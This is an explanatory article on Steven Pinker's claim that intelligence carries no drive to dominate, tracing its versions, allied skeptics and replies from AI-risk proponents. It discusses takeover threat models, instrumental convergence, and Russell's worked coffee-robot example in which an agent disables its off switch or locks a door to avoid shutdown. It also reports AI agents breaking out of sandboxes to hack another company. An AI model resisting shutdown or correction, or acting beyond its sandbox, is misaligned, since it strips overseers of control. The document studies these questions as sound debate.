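# Steven Pinker's "intelligence is not a drive to dominate" argument and its place in AI risk skepticism

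## What Pinker argued about intelligence and the wish to dominate

Steven Pinker is a Harvard psychologist known for popular books on language and the mind and, later, for books arguing that human life has improved. Since the mid-2010s he has been one of the most prominent critics of the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) might take control of the world from people. He argues that being intelligent is not the same as wanting power, and that people who expect intelligent machines to seize power are wrongly generalizing from humans to all intelligent beings.

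Pinker's opponents argue that humans decide the fate of other animals because humans are smarter, not because they are stronger, so a machine much smarter than humans might end up deciding the fate of humans. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom made this case at length in his book *Superintelligence*, and the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave similar public warnings.

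A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. A risk proponent argues that this danger is serious enough to act on. A skeptic thinks the danger is negligible or much overstated, or that the case for it is badly argued, but may still worry about AI's other harms.

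Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent machine might have the goal of curing disease or of counting grains of sand.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. In *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gives the example of a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. Even without hatred or ambition, the system would be helped by having more computers and by getting rid of anyone able to interfere.

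### How the wording developed

Pinker made the core of the argument in *How the Mind Works* (1997), long before the current debate. He asked why the robots of science fiction need orders not to harm anyone, and wrote that malevolence "does not come free with computation but has to be programmed in" (reproduced in the blog post *About Robot Behavior*, 2014). On this view, aggression is a hard engineering problem, like vision or motor coordination, that nobody solves by accident.

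The famous wording dates from November 2014. On the 14th of that month the website Edge.org published a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, compared the belief in an all-powerful coming AI to religious superstition, and Edge's editor, John Brockman, invited short comments, naming Bostrom's new book as part of the background. Pinker was one of eighteen people who responded. MIRI was already quoting his comment on 18 November, which places it within a few days of the talk. Visions of AI catastrophe, Pinker wrote, "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Why would superhumanly intelligent robots want to "depose their masters, massacre bystanders, or take over the world"? (MIRI's quotation has "AI dystopias" where a later clipping, Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), has "AGI dystopias". AGI, artificial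 general intelligence, usually means a machine with something like a person's range of abilities.)

Edge's annual question for 2015 was "What do you think about machines that think?", and Brockman collected 182 answers, according to Gizmodo's *Edge Asks The Intellects*. Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, reused much of the comment nearly word for word and built a longer case around it. He added a suggestion that AI might develop "along female lines", a forecast of slow progress, and an appeal to the ordinary good sense of engineers. He considered the fear of computers running amok "closer to the Y2K bug than the Manhattan Project". Y2K was the date fault that many people expected to cripple computers on 1 January 2000. He also discussed a human villain who builds a robot army. He allowed that this could happen in theory, but said the villain would need technical brilliance,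 a loyal and competent team, perfect secrecy and a great deal of luck.

Around 2016, Pinker brought the argument to a wider audience in a two-minute video for the website Big Think. He traced the fear of AI to the myths of Prometheus and Pandora and put more emphasis on the difference between evolved and designed minds. He again used women as his example of high intelligence without a thirst for power.

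The fullest version of the argument is the chapter on existential threats in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which Popular Science adapted as *We’re told to fear robots*. Pinker argued there that the takeover story confuses intelligence with motivation and treats intelligence as a magic substance that can solve any problem if an agent has enough of it. He also discussed at length the value alignment problem, the worry that an AI might do terrible damage by carrying out a badly specified goal to the letter. In 2015 he had given that worry one sentence, replying that it assumed AI would arrive faster than engineers could design precautions. In the book he called the scenarios "self-refuting". This is the biggest change in the series, because the new reply does not depend on how fast AI improves.

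In 2019, Pinker published *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* in *Possible Minds*, Brockman's collection about the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. Much of the essay repeats the 2018 chapter, but Pinker added the argument that laws, norms and institutions are feedback systems too, and that prophets of runaway technology write as if these did not exist.

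The best-known phrase is missing from the magazine adaptation, and the 2019 essay quotes it only in the introduction. Pinker had not given it up, though, and in a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson he mocked the idea that a tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Readers discussed those words closely in the LessWrong thread *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*. In a statement published in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that talk of an AI threat was "unmoored from evolutionary biology", and he returned to the subject in essays in 2026.

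### Five claims that usually travel together

Pinker makes at least five claims here, though people tend to quote them as a single argument. A reader can accept some of them and reject others.

Pinker's most abstract argument is that goals are distinct from the ability to reach them. He defines intelligence as "the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal", and the goal itself comes from somewhere else. His *Possible Minds* essay explains the theory behind this most clearly. Knowledge, for Pinker, consists of patterns in matter that correspond to states of the world, and reasoning consists of physical operations on those patterns. Purpose is separate, and consists of comparing the current state of the world with a goal state and acting to close the gap. For example, a better processor might let a thermostat forecast the weather and heat the house more cheaply, but it would not change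 the temperature setting or give the thermostat a wish to dominate.

If that is right, it needs explaining why so many people expect intelligence and ambition to arrive together. Pinker's explanation is evolutionary. The only highly intelligent species anyone has met is a product of natural selection, which is a competition, and so human reasoning comes "bundled" with goals such as beating rivals and piling up resources. A drive to dominate, meaning a motive to control or subdue others for its own sake, is on this account part of our ancestry and no part of problem-solving as such. Humans did exterminate and domesticate weaker animals, and technologically advanced societies did enslave others, but these are all cases of evolved minds. To extend them to machines, as Pinker in Popular Science has it, makes about as much sense as worrying that jets, having outflown eagles, will start carrying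 off cattle. A designed intelligence could just as easily resemble the shmoos, the creatures in Al Capp's comic strip *Li'l Abner* who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for human diners. (The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun make a similar evolutionary argument in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*.)

Pinker also argues that takeover fears project a male, status-seeking psychology onto the idea of intelligence. A diagnosis of the people who worry cannot show that they are wrong, since a person can fear something for bad reasons and still be right to fear it. But Pinker also offers evidence. The wish to dominate varies a good deal from person to person, and he thinks it is stronger in men. If women are just as able to solve problems and have, as Pinker puts it, "no desire to annihilate innocents or dominate the civilization", then intelligence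 can exist without the wish to dominate even in the one species where evolution joined them. This is a better argument than the shmoos because it uses a real example instead of a fictional one.

Pinker's claim about safeguards is a prediction about engineers and the pace of their work. In 2015 he put human-level AI "the standard 15-to-25 years away, just as it always has been", and expected engineers to add protections along the way, as they had for table saws, space heaters and cars. In 2018 he gave reasons to expect slow progress. He described intelligence as a collection of "gadgets", each with its own knowledge of some domain, and argued that a system gains that knowledge by testing explanations against the world, which a faster chip cannot speed up. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Ramez Naam, in which a superintelligent AI designs a better processor for itself but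 still needs someone to make it, in a factory that requires enormous amounts of energy, materials from all over the world and specialized equipment. Without human cooperation, he argued, an AI that wanted power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat".

Pinker supports this claim with accident statistics. He reports that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century because governments and engineers studied what went wrong and changed their designs. For AI to end in catastrophe, that practice would have to fail just when the stakes were highest. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Steven Pinker* episode, recorded after the 2018 book came out, he allowed that some engineers may be irresponsible and said that law and regulation should hold them to their own standards. The forecast of slow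 progress now looks poor, but the point about safeguards can still hold if developers continue to release systems in steps and can correct each one before the next.

Pinker also rejects scenarios in which an AI does harm without wanting power. The usual examples are an AI that floods a town to maintain the water level behind a dam, and one that makes paper clips until it has used up everything, including people. Pinker thinks such stories contradict themselves in two ways. They assume designers who are gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also assume an AI that can work out how to rewire a human brain but can't understand an ordinary instruction. He told Lex Fridman that real engineering always trades goals off against each other. Carmakers wanted cars to go fast but still fitted brakes, he said, and a self-driving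 car that takes the shortest route to the airport does not cut across diagonally and run over pedestrians. In an extract that appears in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he uses the term "artificially stupid" for a system that would pursue one goal and ignore every other.

By 2018, Pinker had broadened his idea of intelligence. In the Edge texts, he had described it as skill at finding means to an end. He now wrote that choosing the action "that best satisfies conflicting goals" is intelligence itself rather than an add-on to it, as is understanding what a speaker intends.

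### What risk proponents already accept

Pinker's claim that goals are separate from intelligence is very close to the orthogonality thesis. MIRI immediately noticed and welcomed the agreement. It also shared his complaint about imagining AIs as "megalomaniacal despots", which it called "anthropomorphism". A risk proponent can therefore accept that intelligence brings no lust for power, along with most of Pinker's account of where the human lust for power came from, and still fear an AI takeover.

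Both sides accept that high intelligence does not guarantee any particular goal. This reassures Pinker, because an intelligent machine need not have a dangerous goal, but alarms Bostrom's readers, because it need not have a safe one either. Both inferences are sound, but neither establishes which goals actual machines will have. Pinker's reassurance therefore also depends on a claim he made on the Lex Fridman Podcast, that an AI's goals "will be whatever we set its goals as".

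Pinker and Bostrom disagree most clearly about resources. Pinker lists "amassing resources" alongside "dominating rivals" among the goals that natural selection gave humans. If he is right, a machine will seek power only when someone tells it to, and he told Fridman that giving an autonomous system the goal of maximizing its own power source would be "self evidently idiotic". Bostrom argues for instrumental convergence, under which gathering resources is a means to nearly any goal, so a machine could seek power without being told to.

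This also matters for safeguards, because an AI, unlike a table saw, might try to remove its own. When Pinker asked in 2015 whether an AI would deliberately disable its protections, he replied "Why would it want to?" and went straight on to discuss alpha males. That is a good answer if a drive to dominate is the only possible reason, but it is much weaker if a safeguard can get in the way of the AI's task.

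Pinker's best defense here is his argument about stupidity, though people quote his line about alpha males much more often. Even if power is useful for almost any goal, a system that also gives weight to human safety and understands its instructions as people meant them would still not seek it. This defense works only if engineers can give a machine several goals at once, the machine acts on what they meant, and testing catches failures while people can still fix them.

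## Who took up the argument, and who reached it separately

Many people besides Pinker deny that intelligence brings a wish for power, but only some of them got the idea from him. The science writer Michael Shermer and the political commentator Richard Hanania both name Pinker as a source. The biologist Mark Pagel, the anthropologist John Tooby, and LeCun and Zador make much the same argument without mentioning him. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the economist Robin Hanson belong to neither group, but are included here because other people have grouped them with Pinker. The AI researcher Andrew Ng also dismisses talk of extinction, but his best-known arguments are about timing and regulation.

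### Writers who name Pinker

Shermer is the clearest case of borrowing. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017), he wrote that doomsday scenarios often rest on a "false analogy" between natural and artificial intelligence, and supported this by quoting Pinker's 2015 Edge answer, including the lines about alpha males and female-style AI. He introduced the line about female-style AI as "equally possible", which goes further than the argument allows, because the example of women doesn't show how often machines will turn out the same way.

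Shermer was still asking Pinker about this nine years later. *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), a podcast interview from 27 November, lists among its topics whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power.

Before Shermer's column, an opponent had already quoted Pinker's alpha-male passage in the May 2016 article that Edge excerpted. The article's headline was about why readers needed to take AI seriously. By early 2017, a supporter and a critic had both chosen the same few sentences to represent the skeptical side.

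Hanania published an email exchange with Pinker and wrote that it had helped shape his thinking. The exchange grew out of Hanania's article on diminishing returns to intelligence, the idea that each extra bit of intelligence achieves less than the last. Hanania also asked whether arguments over the g factor, a statistical measure of general mental ability, had led people to picture humans, animals and machines on a single scale. Both topics concern what a very intelligent machine could do, while the line about alpha males concerns what it would want. Hanania is therefore better evidence for the influence of Pinker's views on intelligence than of his views on dominance.

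### The same point from evolutionary science

At least two other contributors to Edge's 2015 question made Pinker's evolutionary argument. Pagel (2015), in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm*, wrote that self-interest belongs to things that "want" to stay alive or reproduce, and that computers don't mind being switched off. To expect hostility from a thinking machine is "to confuse intelligence with aspiration". Pagel argued that humans have both because their ancestors survived a cut-throat competition.

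Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, came even closer to Pinker's wording when he wrote that "our imaginations project primate dominance dramas onto AIs". Pinker makes the same charge of projection but refers to alpha males rather than primates. Tooby also shared Pinker's doubts that intelligence is a single substance. His "iron law" is that any program good at one kind of problem will be bad at others, so intelligence grows only by adding many specialized programs together.

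Neither answer mentions Pinker. Both men could have read his comment of November 2014, which was on the same website, but a simpler explanation is that the point was already common in evolutionary psychology, which studies the mind as a product of natural selection. Tooby helped found the field, and Pinker has long been one of its best-known popularizers. Anyone who thinks of human motives as adaptations will find it odd to expect the same motives in something that never evolved, so a later writer who makes the point need not have taken it from Pinker.

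Pagel and Tooby also attached conditions to their reassurances. Pagel allowed that if machines have to compete for electricity or fuel to survive, and can alter their own behavior, "they could become self-interested" and eventually do terrible things to people. He thought humans would have to set this in motion, and that it would not happen overnight. Tooby's reassurance was about the machines of 2015, which were "only trivially motivated" and could do little more than run refineries or switch furnaces on and off. He wrote that turning them into motivated intelligences able to act in the world "would be insane".

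Tooby's condition matters more now that AI companies sell agents, which carry out long assignments by taking many actions on a computer. People can dispute whether an agent is "motivated" in Tooby's sense, but it has more ways to act than a furnace controller does.

### LeCun's version

Neither LeCun nor Ng credits Pinker with the argument in any known text. They may still have read him, but the resemblance between their words and his is weak evidence of borrowing, because Pagel and Tooby had said very similar things.

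LeCun made the argument as someone who builds the technology. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for his work on neural networks, and was chief AI scientist at Facebook when he and Zador published their article in Scientific American in September 2019. They wrote that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". Horns help an animal fight for rank, but they do not make it want to fight. LeCun and Zador argued that intelligence is also a means, and that animals have both intelligence and a survival instinct only because natural selection favored both. In AI, they wrote, the two are "decoupled", and intelligence can serve whatever goals people give it.

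LeCun and Zador also cited Asian elephants, whose females live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies while the males often fight for dominance. If the two sexes are about equally intelligent, intelligence can't be what makes the males fight. LeCun and Zador suggest that testosterone is the better predictor. Like Pinker's example of women, this shows that an intelligent animal can lack a drive to dominate, but it leaves open whether an intelligent machine might seek control for some other reason. LeCun and the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued over that question on Facebook in 2019.

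In a 2023 interview with the Financial Times, quoted by Business Insider, LeCun said, "Intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate," and added that the two are not linked even in humans. Belshaw, in *AI, domination, and moral character*, reproduces LeCun's next example, that if the smartest people wanted to dominate others, Albert Einstein and other scientists would have been rich and powerful. The example is weak because it assumes that anyone clever who wants power will get it. Belshaw found the general claim reasonable, but he thought it laughable to suggest, as LeCun also did, that engineers could encode "moral character" in AI, given how easily people get around the safeguards on chatbots.

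LeCun's fullest statement is a social media post from the same year, which The Decoder reported. He predicted that humans would remain the "apex species" even after AI became smarter than them, because the apex species is the one that sets the agenda, not the smartest one. He wrote that chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have a drive to dominate, but orangutans, which are "pretty darn smart", do not. He also argued that politicians and business leaders often employ people smarter than themselves, and that most of these employees don't want to take the leader's place. He predicted that engineers would design AI to be like them.

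One of the post's two additions to Pinker's argument is a narrower account of where the drive to dominate comes from. LeCun told TIME that the desire to dominate belongs to species that are both social and hierarchical, and that orangutans have no desire to dominate anybody. Pinker traces the drive to natural selection, but orangutans are products of natural selection too, so if LeCun is right about them, evolution alone is not enough to produce it. LeCun's claim is more specific than Pinker's and easier to check, though he overstates the evidence, since his own article with Zador had said that male orangutans occasionally fight over females. His account is also somewhat circular, because it attributes a drive for rank only to species that have ranks.

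The other addition is a claim about design. Pinker expects engineers to add safeguards as they always have. LeCun has a particular kind of machine in mind, which he calls objective-driven AI. Such a system would plan its actions to satisfy a set of objectives, and some of these would be fixed guardrails. He told TIME that the system "by construction" could not produce an output that broke them, and that writing the guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* has him comparing the remaining risk to that of air travel, which careful engineering and regulation made safe. (TIME's editors added a note to the same comparison, pointing out that thousands of passengers died during the trial and error.)

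If LeCun's design worked, it would answer a worry that Pinker's line about alpha males does not address, which is that a machine might seek power because power is useful for its task. A machine that cannot act outside its guardrails would stay harmless even then. But LeCun also told TIME that nobody had begun to solve the engineering problem, because nobody yet had a good design for a superintelligent system. The large language models behind today's chatbots and agents do not work this way either. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika 2026), LeCun says that a pure language model does not really plan by searching for actions that would bring about a desired state. The guarantee therefore applies to a type of AI that he hopes will replace the current one.

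By autumn 2026, LeCun was running his own company, AMI Labs. He was as dismissive of extinction risk as ever but relied more on other arguments. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about a series of incidents with rogue AI agents. In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun replied that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". His explanation doesn't involve a wish for power, but it implies that an agent can break into another company's systems while doing its job, so his confidence depends on people building better sandboxes.

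박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction at an event in Seoul on 12 October. He argued that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and that no all-powerful system will appear suddenly because progress comes gradually across many fields. He has also said, in *Learning Abstractions*, that machines will certainly match humans in every domain at some point. When that happens, he will no longer be able to argue from the weakness of current systems and would have to rely on his claims about dominance and design.

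### Ng on timing and regulation

Ng, who taught at Stanford and was chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the most quoted joke in this debate. He said in 2015 that there might be a race of killer robots in the far future, but that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars, where no one has landed yet. *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (Montgomery, 2023) gives the remark in full.

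Ng's comparison is about when to start worrying. It leaves open whether killer robots might come, whereas Pinker and LeCun ask why a robot would want to kill anyone. Unlike a claim about motives, the comparison gets weaker as AI improves. Ng also said that "there's a big difference between intelligence and sentience", which is similar to Pinker's distinction between intelligence and goals but not the same, because sentience is the capacity to feel and a machine could pursue a goal without feeling anything.

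In October 2023 Ng made a different charge. He said that large technology companies were encouraging fear of extinction to win regulation that would hold back smaller competitors and open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported two replies. Musk wrote that the risk came from supercomputer clusters costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage", which implies that rules could spare small firms. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, replied that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the threat.

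Like Pinker's charge of projection, Ng's claim offers an explanation of why people worry about AI. Pinker blames a habit of mind, while Ng blames commercial interest, and Hinton's reply applies only to Ng's claim. LeCun shares some of Ng's concern about large companies, and told Fridman in *Transcript for Yann Lecun* that the concentration of power through proprietary AI was a much bigger danger than everything else.

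### People whom others put beside Pinker

In *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a LessWrong discussion of LeCun's apex-species post, one commenter complains about people "talking nonsense in public, like Melanie Mitchell or Steven Pinker". The commenter considers LeCun worse because he runs a powerful laboratory and gives its models away. Hanania, more favorably, introduces Pinker and Hanson as "two of the smartest anti-doomers alive". Neither remark shows that Mitchell or Hanson accepts Pinker's argument about dominance. In a comment that Improve the News dates to July 2023, Mitchell warns instead that talk of an existential threat could wipe out some of AI's benefits.

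Mitchell and LeCun had also argued together at the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, opposing the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, and the physicist Max Tegmark defended the motion. About two-thirds of the audience supported it before the debate, and a slightly smaller majority supported it afterward.

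### Skeptical journalism in 2026

In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned publicly that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Many skeptical articles followed. Pinker's explanation of why people fear AI was already circulating by then, but usually without his name or his phrase about alpha males.

Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, comes closest to Pinker's argument. He argues that people imagine AI rising against humanity because they attribute human emotions and drives to it. He then adds Pagel's exception, that a system able to modify its own code and competing for resources could develop tendencies toward self-preservation without feeling anything. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, published in April 2026, before the Coxon affair, also makes a version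 of the projection argument, saying that tales of AI developing a will to survive "say more about us than they do about language models".

Other skeptics start from different premises. The AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan told Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that the idea of machines coming alive, resenting their exploitation and wiping out humanity was "complete and absolute nonsense", and he wanted the public to focus on nearer risks. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects a specific forecast of extinction by 2030 and complains that such fantasies distract from harms AI is already causing. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the AI industry for imposing the story. When Ball mentions men, he is criticizing the myth of the super-smart men who build AI, not the psychology that people read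 into the machines.

One of these articles agrees with Pinker that AI won't kill everyone, but for a reason that contradicts his argument. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, believes that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be "intelligent enough to value humanity's continued existence". On Pinker's account, intelligence does not supply values of any kind, so an intelligent AI would not automatically be kind or malicious.

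Writers who mention Pinker may cite him for something other than his argument about dominance. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a commentary on Pinker's exchange with Scott Alexander, Robbins (2026) gives Pinker a point for treating intelligence as a mechanism and another for calling numerical estimates of extinction "moods with decimal points".

### Whether the view is mainstream

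Many well-known people are on the skeptical side, but the evidence doesn't support calling Pinker's conclusion the mainstream view. Forlini notes that of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, only LeCun is not deeply concerned about AI's risks. On public opinion, Franzen cites a September 2026 Blue Rose Research poll of about 2,300 people, in which 64 percent thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. Critics have accused the firm of asking leading questions, and the poll came at the height of the Coxon affair.

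Surveys of AI researchers are a better test. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals how likely it was that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording, and between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more. Most thought such an outcome unlikely, but a large share did not consider the risk negligible. These figures don't measure how many researchers agree with Pinker about intelligence and dominance, because someone can accept his premise and still fear a takeover, as MIRI did in 2014.

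## How those who warn of AI risk answered it

Since 2014, people who warn of AI risk have given Pinker much the same reply, that a machine can seek power without valuing it for its own sake, because power helps with almost any task. The blogger Scott Alexander made this case in a letter to Pinker in 2026.

### Pinker becomes the skeptic to answer

In an early online reading group, a commenter wrote an imaginary dialogue between Pinker and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who had argued for instrumental convergence, and asked readers not to take the lines as either man's actual views. In the dialogue, Pinker complains that people picture AIs as alpha males. Omohundro answers that alpha males want resources because resources help them reproduce, and that more resources would also help any other system with goals. Pinker asks why nobody pictures AIs as female. Omohundro replies that women tend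 to stop when they have enough because human wants level off, and that nobody has shown that an AI's wants would do the same. This is a good answer to Pinker's example of women because it offers another reason why an intelligent being might not seek power.

By early 2018, when *Enlightenment Now* came out, Pinker had better-known opponents, including Elon Musk. Pinker had said on a Wired podcast that if Musk were serious about the AI threat, he would stop building self-driving cars. Musk replied on Twitter on 27 February that if even Pinker could not tell narrow AI, such as a car, from general AI, then "humanity is in deep trouble". He wrote that a general AI would have vastly more computing power and an "open-ended utility function", meaning a goal that the machine never finishes, and did not mention alpha males or a wish to dominate. *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker* (Morris, 2018)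 took Musk's side and called Pinker's remark about cars "deeply silly".

In *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, Aaronson admired most of the book but not its pages on AI, where he pointed out that Pinker's claims conflict. Pinker says intelligence is a set of tools with no motives of its own, which implies that a machine could apply enormous intelligence to a goal that people would find insane. Yet he also says that a truly intelligent machine would have too much sense to turn the universe into paper clips. Pinker argues in the book that weighing goals sensibly is part of intelligence, but if so, intelligence and goals are no longer cleanly separate.

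Aaronson also argued that a mammoth could have dismissed humans, when they first appeared, as clever but small and slow, and would have been right for a long time. He doubted that programmers would always choose not to build something destructive, since people had built nuclear weapons for what they considered impeccable moral reasons. Still, he did not consider AI the most pressing danger, because he expected more ordinary threats to arrive sooner.

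Torres, a scholar of existential risk, wrote a long critique of Pinker's chapter on existential threats, then an article in Salon. Torres accused Pinker of attacking straw men, quoting people who disagreed with him, and listing Stuart Russell among the experts who dismissed the danger. Pinker replied in early 2019 that Torres had appealed to authority instead of answering his arguments, and that he had used the quotations as apt sayings, not as evidence of what their authors believed. On Russell, he pointed out that the same article gave reasons for optimism and listed ways to manage the risks. He complained that people like Russell first imagine a machine without obvious safeguards and then announce that it needs them.

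Torres had the stronger argument about Russell, because someone can think a problem is both solvable and serious. But Pinker's complaint about missing safeguards was fair, and Russell had to answer it later that year when LeCun made it too.

### The coffee robot

In September 2019 LeCun posted his article with Zador on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the argument that followed. Elliot Olds, a commenter, objected that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown, since it could make no money while switched off. Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, turned the objection into a small mathematical example.

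Russell used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent takes actions with uncertain effects and tries to collect as much reward as it can. The robot in his example gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off before it succeeds, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that the best plan includes pressing the button, however small the chance of interference.

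In a milder version, the robot can only disable its own off switch. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 0.1 chance that someone will switch the robot off first. Disabling the switch takes time and effort, which subtracts 0.02. Now suppose the designers add a penalty of 0.2 for tampering with the switch.

| What the robot does | Value without a penalty | Value with a penalty of 0.2 |
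|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Disables the switch | 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 | 1 − 0.02 − 0.2 = 0.78 |

Without the penalty, the robot does better by disabling the switch, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct or a desire for control. Adding the penalty makes leaving the switch alone the better choice.

The robot will disable the switch whenever the chance of shutdown, multiplied by the value of the task, is greater than the cost plus the penalty. Here that product is 0.1, so any penalty above 0.08 is enough to prevent it. But if the task were worth 10, the robot would get 9 by leaving the switch alone and 9.78 by disabling it, even with the same penalty. A penalty that is large enough for the coffee task can therefore be too small for a more valuable one.

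### LeCun's answer and Russell's rejoinder

LeCun said that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people are clever enough to build superintelligent machines but stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He mainly replied that designers can add safeguard terms to the objective, like the penalty here, and can add more when they discover behavior they had not foreseen. He compared the worry to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which he considered true but irrelevant because no one has a reason to leave out the brakes.

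LeCun also argued that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself. That is true of the model, but it doesn't apply to Olds's stock trader, whose job never ends. He added that even a superintelligent machine would be open to physical attack, and that a second machine built only to stop a rogue one would win if it had similar computing power. Aaronson had already written that anyone who counts on good AIs to fight bad ones is no longer far from the position of people who worry about AI risk.

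Zador doubted that attacking people would be the best plan in practice, because people would retaliate. The arithmetic partly supports him. If people had a 0.3 chance of stopping the robot even after it disabled the switch, the value of disabling it would fall to 0.68 and the robot would leave the switch alone. But this deterrent lasts only as long as people can stop the machine. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he was trying to avoid.

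Russell's main reply was that companies already put wrong objectives into powerful systems. LeCun had mentioned that several years earlier Facebook had stopped maximizing clickthroughs, the number of times users click on what they see. Russell said it had stopped because clickthroughs were the wrong objective. LeCun had said only a fool would make such a mistake, but Facebook's designers had made it with a platform that was not especially clever and reached billions of people.

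LeCun found the story unremarkable, because people had noticed the bad effects and changed the objective. He suggested both sides could agree that designers must be able to update an objective, because nobody can foresee all its consequences. He thought they still disagreed about how likely people were to accidentally build a powerful machine whose objective nobody could change.

If someone changes the coffee robot's objective from coffee to tea, it will fetch less coffee, so its present objective gives it the same reason to prevent the change as to prevent a shutdown. Facebook's engineers could fix their system because the software had no way to plan against them. A penalty for tampering with the switch may also fail to cover other ways of preventing a shutdown. Suppose the robot can lock the kitchen door so that nobody reaches the switch, and this lowers the value of the outcome by 0.05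 but incurs no penalty. Locking the door is then worth 0.95, more than leaving people free to intervene.

Russell's example proves that an agent can have a reason to resist shutdown with no drive to dominate, and so refutes the claim that self-protection must be built in. It doesn't show how often real machines will behave this way, because the result depends on assuming that the robot has a fixed objective, knows about the switch, can do something about it and works out the best plan. LeCun objected that essentially no AI system of 2019 was like that. Developers trained systems in advance to meet an objective, and the finished systems then carried out their tasks without referring to it.

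That objection concerns how closely real systems resemble the model, which can change as the systems do. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* still listed resisting shutdown and long-term planning among the skills AI would have to get much better at before a catastrophe was possible.

Bengio, who moderated much of the argument, thought the disagreement depended on whether people can solve the value alignment problem. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, while Russell was not. Bengio found it unclear whether the problem could be solved for certain, but thought it reasonable to hope so.

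### Pinker and Russell in 2020

Pinker discussed the same argument with Russell in June 2020, on the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations*. By then he divided AI risk scenarios into two kinds, those about a will to power and those about collateral damage from a badly chosen goal. He said the second kind was more common, and he still rejected the first on evolutionary grounds.

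He also answered the claim that survival is useful for any goal. He said that an iPhone does nothing to stop its owner from dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings because evolution programmed it to protect the colony. The phone is a weak example because it doesn't make plans. The bee shows that a system won't always preserve itself, but the coffee robot would also sacrifice itself if that were the best way to get the coffee delivered. Instrumental convergence is only the claim that a system will protect itself when doing so helps its goal.

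Russell complained that Pinker was putting up "one straw man after another". Pinker answered that he had tried to avoid straw men and had taken one of the odder scenarios, in which an AI gives people tumors to find a cure for cancer, from Russell's own book. Later in the conversation, Russell called the will to dominance "another straw man" and said he knew of no serious thinker on existential risk who saw it as the problem.

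Russell's book *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019, argues that adding more and more terms to a machine's objective is the wrong way to make it safe. He told Pinker that the difference between one goal and many was "a complete red herring", because any set of goals amounts to a ranking of possible futures, and the danger is that the ranking omits something people care about. Nobody listing human values would think to include the color of the sky, he said, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. A powerful optimizer will tend to push whatever the list leaves out to an extreme if that improves its score on the rest.

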